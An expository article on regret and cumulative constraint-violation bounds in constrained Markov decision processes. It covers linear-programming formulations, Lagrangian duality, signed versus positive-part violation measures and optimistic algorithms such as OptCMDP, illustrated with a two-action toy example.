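# Regret bounds on cumulative constraint violation in constrained Markov decision processes

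## The learning problem: maximising reward under a cost limit in an unknown environment

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice under uncertainty. An agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, collects a reward and moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it now underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs and requires the expected total of each to stay below a given limit. The standard reference on the theory is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph.

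Driving is a common example. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) describes a car that should reach its destination without going off the road, speeding or hitting other cars. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the examples of power grids, where repeated breaches of a limit build up mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. If the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves, finding the best policy within the limit is a routine computation. An agent that has to learn the environment by acting in it will usually break the limit along the way, because at first it cannot tell which policies respect the limit. The theorems in this field bound the total size of these breaches.

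### The model

Most of these theorems use the episodic version of the model. It has $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in one episode, and every episode starts in the same state $s_1$. At step $h$, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ receives a random reward with mean $r_h(s,a)$ and pays a random cost with mean $d_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1. It then moves to state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ assigns to every step and state a probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ for each action, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action each time. The expected reward and expected cost of a policy over an episode are

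$$V_r^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big], \qquad V_d^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H d_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and the problem is to find

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_d^\pi \le \alpha,$$

where the limit $\alpha$ lies between 0 and $H$. With several costs there is one such inequality for each. Many papers instead require the expected total of some utility to stay above a threshold $c$. This is the same problem in other clothes: if the utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, count $1-u$ as the cost and $H-c$ as the limit. Either way the constraint binds the expectation, so a single run can cost more than $\alpha$ even under a policy that satisfies it.

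An example with one state, one step and two actions illustrates most of what follows. The "fast" action has reward 1 and cost 1, the "slow" action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.5. A policy is a single number $x$, the probability of playing fast, and the expected reward and expected cost both equal $x$. The best policy within the limit is $x = 0.5$, which earns 0.5. Always playing fast exceeds the limit by 0.5, and always playing slow earns nothing, so neither deterministic policy is optimal. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses almost the same toy problem. Later sections return to this example because readers can check every quantity in it by hand.

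### The known problem is a linear program

Backward induction solves an ordinary MDP by finding the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the start. It works because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there or on what it would have done elsewhere. A limit on total expected cost removes this independence, because the costs in all possible futures count towards the same limit.

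Szepesvári gives a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay, which changes neither its reward nor a second score, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from the score. An agent that starts in the right state adds 1 to both. Only the first step counts, and the expected score must be at least zero. If the agent always starts on the left, it has to stay there. If it starts there only 60% of the time, the expected gain of 0.4 from starting on the right allows it to move right with probability 2/3. How the agent should act on the left therefore depends on the chance of starting on the right, even in runs where it started on the left. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that, under constraints on expected state-action frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, on which backward induction relies.

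The way round this is to stop optimising over policies and to optimise over how often each action happens in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy is the list of probabilities

$$q_h^\pi(s,a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_h = s,\ a_h = a).$$

In these terms the expected cost is a plain weighted sum, $V_d^\pi = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h^\pi(s,a)\, d_h(s,a)$, and the same goes for reward. A set of non-negative numbers $q$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the probability of being in each state equals the probability of arriving there:

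$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } h \ge 2,$$

with all the probability on $s_1$ at the first step. These conditions are linear in $q$, and so are the objective and the limit. The whole problem is therefore a linear program with $HSA$ variables, which standard solvers handle. To read the policy off the solution, divide: $\pi_h(a \mid s) = q_h(s,a) / \sum_b q_h(s,b)$, with any choice of action in states that the agent never reaches.

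The geometry of the linear program also explains why the best policy may have to randomise. The occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Without a constraint, some corner is always optimal. The cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge. The optimum may be at one of these new corners, which is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of that edge. In the two-action example, the polytope is the segment from slow to fast, and the cut falls in the middle.

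One constraint requires mixing at most two deterministic policies. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) generalises this to $M$ constraints for discounted rewards, showing that some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the bound for long-run averages by counting only the constraints that bind at the optimum. If those span $r$ dimensions, $r+1$ deterministic policies suffice.

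Some engineers prefer deterministic policies, and Szepesvári concedes that a system that randomises its actions is hard to explain and to hold to account. But allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much reward as the difference between the best policy and the worst. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large instances.

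### A price on cost

Instead of forbidding excess cost, one can charge for it. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a price in units of reward per unit of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_d^\pi - \alpha).$$

For a fixed price the constraint disappears. What remains is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda d$, and backward induction works again. Write $D(\lambda)$ for the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches at price $\lambda$. This can never be lower than the constrained optimum $V^\star$, because a policy that respects the limit pays no charge and may even earn a rebate. Every price thus gives an upper bound on $V^\star$. Strong duality is the statement that the best of these bounds is exact:

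$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda) = V^\star.$$

In the two-action example, $L = x - \lambda(x - 0.5)$. When $\lambda < 1$, the agent maximises $L$ by always playing fast, so $D(\lambda) = 1 - 0.5\lambda$. When $\lambda > 1$, it maximises $L$ by always playing slow, so $D(\lambda) = 0.5\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 1$ with value 0.5, which is the best policy's reward, so the optimal multiplier is 1. The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward increases as the limit is raised, so raising the limit from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the best reward by 0.01.

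Strong duality needs a proof because expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Averaging two policies state by state does not average their rewards, because early choices affect which states come up later. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for discounted problems with continuous states using occupancy measures. Given two policies, some third policy has the weighted average of their occupancy measures, so its reward and costs are weighted averages too. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limits, which implies strong duality if some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. With finitely many states, linear-programming duality gives the same result.

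That proviso is known as Slater's condition, and it does a second job in the learning theory. It asks for a policy $\bar\pi$ with

$$V_d^{\bar\pi} \le \alpha - \xi \quad \text{for some } \xi > 0.$$

The Slater gap $\xi$ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the limit. In the example the safest policy is always slow, with cost 0, so the gap is 0.5. A positive gap caps the price. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$, strong duality gives

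$$V^\star = D(\lambda^\star) \ge L(\bar\pi,\lambda^\star) \ge V_r^{\bar\pi} + \lambda^\star \xi,$$

and rearranging gives $\lambda^\star \le (V^\star - V_r^{\bar\pi})/\xi \le H/\xi$. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, and Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, both use the cruder cap $H/\xi$, which is 2 in the example. The finer ratio, which Efroni and colleagues call $\rho$, is $(0.5 - 0)/0.5 = 1$ and happens to be exact here. When even the safest policy barely meets the limit, $\xi$ is tiny and the cap is enormous. This is why guarantees that rest on multipliers tend to degrade as the gap shrinks.

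Even with the optimal multiplier $\lambda$, solving the resulting ordinary MDP may not give the optimal policy, because other policies can also maximise the Lagrangian. In the example, the Lagrangian at $\lambda = 1$ equals 0.5 for every $x$, so the policy that always plays fast ties with the optimal one while exceeding the limit by 0.5. At any other $\lambda$, the maximiser is one of the two extreme values of $x$.

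Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only uniform play leaves that opponent unable to gain by switching strategies. Tran and colleagues likewise warn against confusing a CMDP with the unconstrained MDP that results from fixing $\lambda$.

The same difficulty arises in problems with more than one state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that patrols three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of the first two and, subject to that, as much time as possible at the third. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. However, even though the duality gap is zero, no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that an agent maximising the weighted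 sum will meet the patrol requirements. The paper's solution is to keep updating the multiplier while the agent acts and to treat it as part of the state.

### Learning over K episodes

So far we have assumed that the transitions $p$, rewards $r$ and costs $d$ are known. In the online problem the learner does not know them, but it does know the states, the actions, the horizon and usually the limit. (In the setting of Zuo and colleagues, the learner also estimates the limit from noisy observations.) Learning runs for $K$ episodes. Before episode $k$, the learner uses the data from earlier episodes to choose a policy $\pi_k$. It then follows that policy for $H$ steps and records the states, rewards and costs.

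Two totals measure how well it did. Regret is the reward lost against always playing the best policy $\pi^\star$ that meets the constraints:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_r^{\pi^\star} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

Total violation is the sum, over the same episodes, of $V_d^{\pi_k} - \alpha$, the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. Definitions differ on whether an episode below the limit counts as zero or offsets violations in other episodes. Both totals use the policies' true expected values, which the learner never observes directly, since it sees only one noisy run of each policy.

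Neither regret nor total violation is enough to judge a learner on its own. Efroni and colleagues point out that the regret of a single episode can be negative, because a policy that exceeds the limit may earn more than the best policy that stays within it. Over 10,000 episodes of the two-action example, a learner that always plays fast has a regret of −5,000 and a total violation of 5,000. A learner that always plays slow has a regret of 5,000 and never exceeds the limit. Neither has learned anything, yet the first would satisfy an upper bound on regret alone, and the second would satisfy one on violation alone.

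The usual aim is for both totals to grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than $K$, so that the average per episode tends to zero. One can expect growth of about $\sqrt{K}$, because the average of $n$ noisy observations of a cost typically misses the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the policy in episode $k$ overshoots the limit by $1/\sqrt{k}$, the overshoots add up to about $2\sqrt{K}$, or 199 after 10,000 episodes. Zuo and colleagues list one earlier method with a weaker guarantee, which grows like $K^{6/7}$. With all constants set to 1, the rates compare as follows.

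| Growth of the total | Total at K = 10,000 | Average per episode | Total at K = 1,000,000 | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{K}$ | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| $K^{6/7}$ | 2,683 | 0.27 | 138,950 | 0.14 |
| $K$ | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Every bound except the one in the last row is sublinear, but at $K^{6/7}$, running 100 times as many episodes only about halves the average excess per episode. The average also reveals little about individual episodes. A total excess of 100 over 10,000 episodes could come from exceeding the limit by 0.01 in every episode or by 0.5 in just 200 of them.

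A rate of $O(\sqrt{K})$ means at most a constant times $\sqrt{K}$, and $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K})$ also leaves out powers of logarithms. At $K = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{K}$ is 100 and the natural logarithm of $K$ is about 9.2, so one omitted logarithm raises the bound from 100 to about 921, and two raise it to roughly 8,500, compared with 10,000 for a linear bound.

The factors in front of $\sqrt{K}$ can matter even more. Efroni and colleagues prove one bound that holds with a probability the user can set close to 1 and has the leading term $\sqrt{S N H^4 K}$, where $N$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. With $S = N = H = 10$, this term is $1{,}000\sqrt{K}$. A learner can exceed the limit by at most $H$ in each episode, so the total violation is never more than $10K$. The leading term is smaller than this trivial bound only after 10,000 episodes.

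## Ways of totalling violation, and what each one hides

Write $v_k = V_d^{\pi_k} - \alpha$ for the excess in episode $k$, which is positive if the policy breaks the limit and negative if it leaves slack, and $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. Signed violation adds up the excesses as they stand,

$$S_K = \sum_{k=1}^K v_k,$$

so slack in one episode offsets a breach in another. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the positive part of this sum, $[S_K]_+$. Positive-part violation clips each episode before adding,

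$$P_K = \sum_{k=1}^K [v_k]_+,$$

so slack earns no credit. The strictest requirement does without a total: $v_k \le 0$ in every episode. Because the learner works from random data, Liu and colleagues ask only that all $K$ episodes respect the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the user picks. All four measures treat the episode as a unit, so a cheap step can still make up for an expensive one, which the step-wise constraints of *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rule out.

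Authors use the same names for different totals, so only the formula reliably shows which one a paper bounds. Most call signed totals "weak" and positive-part totals "strong", "hard" or "cancellation-free". But *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses "soft" for $[S_K]_+$, while *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) uses "soft" for the positive-part total and "hard" for a limit that the learner meets in every round. Even "zero violation" is ambiguous. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) compares ten algorithms and lists zero violation for three of them. For two, the zero is a positive-part total, so no episode breaks the limit. For the third, Triple-Q, it is a signed total, which can be zero even when many episodes break the limit.

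### Which guarantee implies which

The difference between the two main totals is the slack that the signed one credits:

$$P_K - S_K = \sum_{k=1}^K [-v_k]_+ \ge 0.$$

Since $P_K$ is also never negative, $S_K \le [S_K]_+ \le P_K$. Any upper bound on the positive-part violation $P_K$ therefore holds for $[S_K]_+$, and any upper bound on $[S_K]_+$ holds for $S_K$. Safety in every episode implies all of these bounds, because $P_K = 0$ exactly when no episode breaks the limit.

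Clipping the signed sum at the end discards unused allowance but does not make a bound on it any stricter, because for any $B \ge 0$, $S_K \le B$ and $[S_K]_+ \le B$ are equivalent. The two quantities differ only when slack outweighs excess. In the two-action example, the learner that always plays slow has a signed violation of −5,000 after 10,000 episodes, which clipping turns into 0.

A bound on the signed total does not bound the positive-part total. Suppose the learner alternates between slow and fast, starting with slow. The slow episodes have an excess of −0.5 and the fast ones +0.5, so after 10,000 episodes the signed violation is 0. The positive-part violation is 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500, and it grows by 0.5 with every second episode. Because the running signed total is always −0.5 or 0, this learner meets Liu and colleagues' definition of bounded violation, $\sup_K [S_K]_+ < \infty$,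 with a constant of zero, even though it breaks the limit in half of all episodes forever. By contrast, a learner that plays fast with probability 0.51 in every episode has an expected excess of 0.01 each time. It has no negative excesses to offset the positive ones, so both totals are 100 after 10,000 episodes.

A small positive-part total also does not imply safety in every episode. A learner that plays fast in the first episode and the best policy in every later one has $P_K = 0.5$ for every $K$. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026), which studies how to schedule sensor updates that must arrive before their data are too old, proves the same point with a schedule that misses the first deadline but keeps a total of 1.

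A signed bound limits the expected cost of the average policy. If someone draws one of the $K$ policies at random after learning and runs it for an episode, the expected cost over both the draw and the episode exceeds the limit by exactly $S_K/K$. For the alternating learner this excess is zero, and the mixture is optimal. But the drawn policy has an even chance of being one that always plays fast. This makes the signed bound a poor basis for deployment because, as Tran and colleagues point out, a robot ultimately runs a single policy, not an average over training. A positive-part bound is better here because the probability that the drawn policy exceeds the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $P_K/(K\varepsilon)$.

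### The same choice for regret

The regret defined earlier is also a signed total: $R_K = \sum_k g_k$, where $g_k = V_r^{\pi^\star} - V_r^{\pi_k}$ is negative whenever an unsafe policy earns more than the best safe one. Positive-part regret is $R_K^+ = \sum_k [g_k]_+$. As with violation, $R_K \le R_K^+$, and the alternating learner shows that the reverse inequality can fail. It gains 0.5 over the best safe policy in each fast episode and loses 0.5 in each slow one, so its signed regret is 0 and its positive-part regret is 2,500. It therefore looks perfect under the signed measures of both regret and violation. Müller and colleagues use the same pattern to show that signed regret can be zero for an algorithm that is unsafe in every other episode.

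Strong duality limits how much the unsafe episodes can hide. At the optimal multiplier,

$$V^\star = D(\lambda^\star) \ge L(\pi_k, \lambda^\star) = V_r^{\pi_k} - \lambda^\star v_k,$$

and therefore $-g_k \le \lambda^\star v_k$. A policy can beat the best safe one only by breaking the limit, and it gains at most $\lambda^\star$ for each unit of excess. Since $[g_k]_+ = g_k + [-g_k]_+$, adding over the episodes gives

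$$R_K^+ \le R_K + \lambda^\star P_K.$$

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, prove this for constrained contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a new context in each round and takes a single action. The proof uses only duality, so it also holds for CMDPs. For the alternating learner, with $\lambda^\star = 1$, the inequality becomes 2,500 ≤ 0 + 2,500, so it cannot be improved in general. Bounds on signed regret and positive-part violation therefore imply a bound on positive-part regret, with an extra factor of $\lambda^\star$, which can be as large as $H/\xi$. Positive-part violation cannot be bounded in the same way.

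Adding the same inequality without clipping gives $R_K \ge -\lambda^\star S_K$, so regret can be very negative only if signed violation is large. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a version of this for long-run averages, in place of the cruder bound that regret over $T$ steps is at least $-T$. If an analysis shows that $R_K + \Lambda S_K \le B$ for some constant $\Lambda > \lambda^\star$, combining this with the lower bound on $R_K$ gives $S_K \le B/(\Lambda - \lambda^\star)$.

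Several learners in the two-action example compare as follows over 10,000 episodes.

| Learner | Signed violation | Positive-part violation | Episodes over the limit | Signed regret | Positive-part regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow and fast in turn | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Fast with probability 0.51 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | −100 | 0 |
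| Fast in 200 episodes, best safe policy otherwise | 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 | 0 |
| Always fast | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | −5,000 | 0 |
| Always slow | −5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Whether reward needs positive parts is debatable. Müller and colleagues concede that an agent managing wealth might reasonably offset losses in some episodes with gains in others, though this would be unacceptable for safety. They still prefer positive parts for both, and give an example where these measure exactly what the agent loses: a supervisor pays out each episode's return only up to what a safe policy could have earned. Letting gains offset losses in reward would not have improved their theorems.

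### What a positive-part bound buys

If $P_K \le B$, at most $B/\varepsilon$ episodes exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more, because each of them adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the total. Müller and colleagues conclude that when the total grows sublinearly, the fraction of such episodes tends to zero for any fixed $\varepsilon$. For example, with a bound of $\sqrt{K}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes (10%) can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, and at most 10,000 of the first million (1%). A signed bound gives no such count, as the alternating learner shows.

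The usefulness of the count depends heavily on the rate. The algorithm of Müller and colleagues has a bound of order $K^{13/14}$. With all constants set to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound allows every episode to be unsafe unless $K$ exceeds $10^{14}$.

A learner that is nearly safe in most episodes can become fully safe in most episodes by aiming for a tighter limit, $\alpha - \varepsilon$. Any episode that breaks the true limit then exceeds the tightened one by more than $\varepsilon$, so at most $B/\varepsilon$ episodes can break it. For a total violation of order $K^a$, Müller and colleagues suggest a shift $\varepsilon$ of order $K^{(a-1)/2}$, which shrinks as $K$ grows but slowly enough for the fraction of unsafe episodes to vanish. With a bound of $\sqrt{K}$ and 10,000 episodes, the shift is 0.1 and at most 1,000 episodes break the true limit. Tightening the limit also lowers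 reward. In the two-action example, the best policy under the tightened limit earns 0.4 per episode instead of 0.5, a loss of 1,000 over the run.

### What it leaves open

Positive-part violation does not distinguish a few large breaches from many small ones, as the two learners with a total of 100 in the table show. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, make the same criticism of regret in ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that in drug treatment one wants to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects, which is not possible from a sum alone.

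Sublinear growth also does not mean that breaches stop. Suppose a learner plays fast in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and plays the best safe policy in between. After $K$ episodes it has broken the limit about $\sqrt{K}$ times, and its total is about $0.5\sqrt{K}$. The average excess tends to zero, yet the learner commits 100 full-sized breaches in the first 10,000 episodes and 1,000 in the first million, and the total has no upper bound. Dann and colleagues attribute similar behaviour in many optimistic algorithms to confidence intervals whose width contains the logarithm of the number of episodes. These intervals make the algorithms return to every action in every state infinitely often. If the total instead stays below a constant $B$ for all $K$, there can be at most $B/\varepsilon$ breaches of size $\varepsilon$ or more over an unlimited run, so the excess must tend to zero.

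The alternative is to bound the counts directly. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee caps the number of episodes in which the learner misses its target by more than one chosen $\varepsilon$. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this does not constrain the learner at other levels of accuracy; for instance, it could miss by $\varepsilon/2$ forever. Dann and colleagues therefore introduced Uniform-PAC, which requires a cap for every $\varepsilon$ at once, with the cap growing no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

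Such caps also control the total. Let $N_K(\varepsilon)$ be the number of the first $K$ episodes with an excess above $\varepsilon$. Then $P_K$ is the area under $N_K$, and if $N_K(\varepsilon) \le C/\varepsilon^2$ for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P_K = \int_0^H N_K(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon \le \int_0^\infty \min\{K,\ C/\varepsilon^2\}\, d\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{CK}.$$

The converse is false. The learner that plays fast in episodes 1, 4, 9 and so on has a total violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ but infinitely many breaches of 0.5.

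Kitamura and colleagues proved the first Uniform-PAC guarantee for learning in an unknown CMDP, covering both lost reward and violation. Their cap grows like $\varepsilon^{-7}$, which the same calculation converts into the $K^{6/7}$ rate mentioned earlier. The guarantee implies that the policies converge to optimal, safe ones with high probability; a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ alone is not enough to show this. But the cap also contains the factor $H^{25}$. For a horizon of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these two factors alone come to $10^{32}$ episodes, so the guarantee is useful for what it rules out in the limit but has no bearing on runs of practical length.

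### Several constraints

With $I$ constraints, let $v_{i,k}$ be the excess over limit $i$ in episode $k$. Efroni and colleagues add up each constraint separately and then take the worst, as do most later authors. Kitamura and colleagues take the worst constraint within each episode. For positive-part totals the two are related by

$$\max_i \sum_k [v_{i,k}]_+ \ \le\ \sum_k \max_i [v_{i,k}]_+ \ \le\ I \cdot \max_i \sum_k [v_{i,k}]_+.$$

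The gap can be as large as the factor $I$. Suppose a learner breaks one limit by 0.5 in odd episodes and a second limit by 0.5 in even ones. After 10,000 episodes, each constraint has a total of 2,500, so the maximum of the totals is also 2,500. But every episode is unsafe, and summing the worst violation in each episode gives 5,000. The same factor applies when counting unsafe episodes. If the maximum of the separate totals is at most $B$, up to $IB/\varepsilon$ episodes may exceed some limit by $\varepsilon$.

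### Bounds at the end and bounds along the way

A bound on signed violation at episode $K$ places almost no restriction on the total at earlier episodes. A learner that plays fast for 5,000 episodes and slow for the next 5,000 ends with a total of 0, even though its total was 2,500 halfway through. Efroni and colleagues exclude this by proving their signed bounds for every $K' \le K$. Those bounds still allow the reverse order, where a learner plays slow for 5,000 episodes, reaches a total of −2,500, and then plays fast for 5,000 episodes without its total rising above zero. Total positive-part violation never falls, so a bound on it at the end also holds at every earlier episode.

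If a bound holds with 95% probability at each individual episode, the chance that it fails at some point in a long run can be much higher than 5%. Dann and colleagues therefore distinguish bounds that hold for one run length, fixed in advance, from uniform bounds, which hold for all run lengths at once with the stated probability.

Many algorithms also require $K$, the number of episodes, to be set in advance. Kitamura and colleagues list ten earlier papers on CMDPs whose methods work only for a fixed number of episodes, and the step size in Müller and colleagues' algorithm is proportional to $K^{-5/7}$. In a theorem about such a method, each value of $K$ refers to a separate run with its own settings. "The average violation tends to zero" therefore means that runs planned to be longer have lower averages. It implies nothing about a learner that continues past its planned $K$ episodes.

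### Which measure suits which harm

Signed violation is the right measure when the harm depends only on the sum and unused allowance can offset later excess. An average energy allowance works this way, since a plant that uses 1 unit one day and none the next uses the same total as one that uses half a unit daily. Limits on average load and advertising budgets work the same way; *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives advertising budgets as an example of a constraint. If the resource comes from a store that can run out, such as a battery, the bound must also hold at every step along the way. Some methods build up slack deliberately. In conservative exploration, as Efroni and colleagues describe it, the learner's cumulative performance must never fall too far below that of a known baseline policy, and the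 learner plays the baseline so that it can experiment later without breaking this limit.

Signed totals are not always suitable for money, though. Müller and colleagues consider an investor with a budget of 0.5 per round and three options: a risky one that costs 0.9 and returns 1, a cautious one that costs 0.1 and returns 0.2, and a compromise that costs 0.5 and returns 0.6. Alternating between risky and cautious earns as much as the compromise and has a signed violation of zero. But it puts the investor 0.4 into debt every other round, and these debts add up to 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. If each debt carries its own risk of ruin, a surplus in the next round does not undo that risk.

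Offsetting is hard to justify when the violations are crashes. Müller and colleagues and Stradi and colleagues both argue that driving too cautiously in one episode does not undo a collision in another. In experiments on choosing among ready-made controllers for a quadrotor and for a building, Pandit and colleagues compared their method, which is designed for positive-part violation, with two kinds of method that use the signed excess. Their method had 6 to 9 times lower positive-part violation, with lower or comparable regret.

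Using positive-part violation assumes that harm is proportional to excess, so fifty breaches of 0.01 count the same as one of 0.5. Zuo and colleagues give two applications for it, and the assumption suits gradual wear on a power grid much better than anaesthesia, where one would want to cap the number of large breaches or rule them out entirely. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* takes the second approach for sensor scheduling, because a single missed deadline can trip a circuit breaker. Its method forces every decision into the safe set before the scheduler carries it out, and uses the running total only as a check afterwards.

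## Optimistic planning: positive-part violation of order √K from a linear program

A learner that starts without any safe policy can keep its positive-part violation to order $\sqrt{K}$. Efroni and colleagues proved this in 2020 for OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, two algorithms that solve a linear program before every episode. Both are optimistic, meaning that they plan with the most favourable rewards, costs and transitions that the data still allow. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) credits both algorithms with regret and positive-part violation of order $\sqrt{K}$.

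Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) note in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* that a learner can get stuck if it instead plans as if the averages observed so far were correct, because there may be arbitrarily long stretches in which no policy meets the limit in the estimated model.

Optimism about reward alone also fails to control constraint violation. In their example, each step in state 2 has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and each step in state 1 has zero reward and cost. One action moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 with an unknown probability $\theta > 0.5$, and every other transition has probability 0.5. UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm for problems without constraints, soon settles on that action, which has an average cost of $2\theta/(1+2\theta)$ per step. If $\theta = 0.75$ and the limit is 0.55, the average cost is 0.6, so the total excess grows by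 about 0.05 per step and reaches about 500 after 10,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues therefore jointly choose a model and a policy that meets the limit in that model. They study a single unbroken run of $T$ steps and prove bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ on expected regret and signed violation. OptCMDP applies the same idea to episodes and has stronger guarantees.

### Estimates and plausible models

Let $n$ be the number of earlier episodes in which the learner took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. From these visits it computes the average reward $\bar r_h(s,a)$, the average cost $\bar d_h(s,a)$ and the share $\bar p_h(s' \mid s,a)$ of moves to each next state. (Efroni and colleagues minimise a cost where this account maximises a reward, which only flips a sign.) For rewards and costs the margin of error is

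$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{L}{\max(n,1)}}, \qquad L = 2\ln\frac{6SAH(I+1)K}{\delta},$$

where $I$ is the number of constraints. For a transition probability, the margin is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}} + \frac{1}{n},$$

again up to logarithms. The second formula is narrower for rare transitions. After 100 visits, a next state that came up 30 times has a margin of about 0.056, and one that never came up has a margin of 0.01. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true reward, cost and transition probability lies within its margin in all $K$ episodes at once.

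A model is plausible if all its rewards, costs and transition probabilities lie within these margins. Before each episode, OptCMDP looks for the plausible model and policy with the highest expected reward, among those pairs in which the policy meets the limit in that model. The choice of rewards and costs is easy, since higher rewards and lower costs can only help:

$$\tilde r = \bar r + \beta, \qquad \tilde d = \bar d - \beta.$$

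There is no such shortcut for the transitions, because a state with high rewards may also have high costs, so the learner has to choose the transitions and the policy together.

### The extended linear program

With known transitions, the conditions on the occupancy measure $q$ are linear. If the transitions are also variables, these conditions contain the products $p \cdot q$ and are no longer linear. The way out is to optimise over the products themselves,

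$$z_h(s,a,s') = p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, q_h(s,a),$$

the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in $s$, takes $a$ and moves to $s'$. The program is then

$$\max_{z \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde d_h(s,a) \le \alpha,$$

$$\sum_{x,b} z_{h-1}(x,b,s) = \sum_{a,y} z_h(s,a,y) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and } h \ge 2,$$

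$$(\bar p - \beta^p)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; (\bar p + \beta^p)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y),$$

with all the probability on $s_1$ at the first step. The last line keeps each transition probability within its margin $\beta^p$, and it is linear because the sum over $y$ is just $q_h(s,a)$. Dividing $z_h(s,a,s')$ by that sum gives the optimistic transitions $\tilde p$. Adding up $z$ over next states gives $q$, from which the learner reads off its policy $\pi_k$ as before. It then plays $\pi_k$ for one episode, updates its averages and solves the program again.

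### Why slack plays no part in the proof

If all the margins hold, the true transitions are plausible and the lowered costs are at most the true costs. The best safe policy $\pi^\star$, combined with the true transitions, therefore satisfies the program's constraints in every episode. So the program always has a solution, and the optimistic reward of that solution is at least $V^\star$. The argument requires only that some policy meets the limit. It does not require a Slater gap or a safe policy known in advance.

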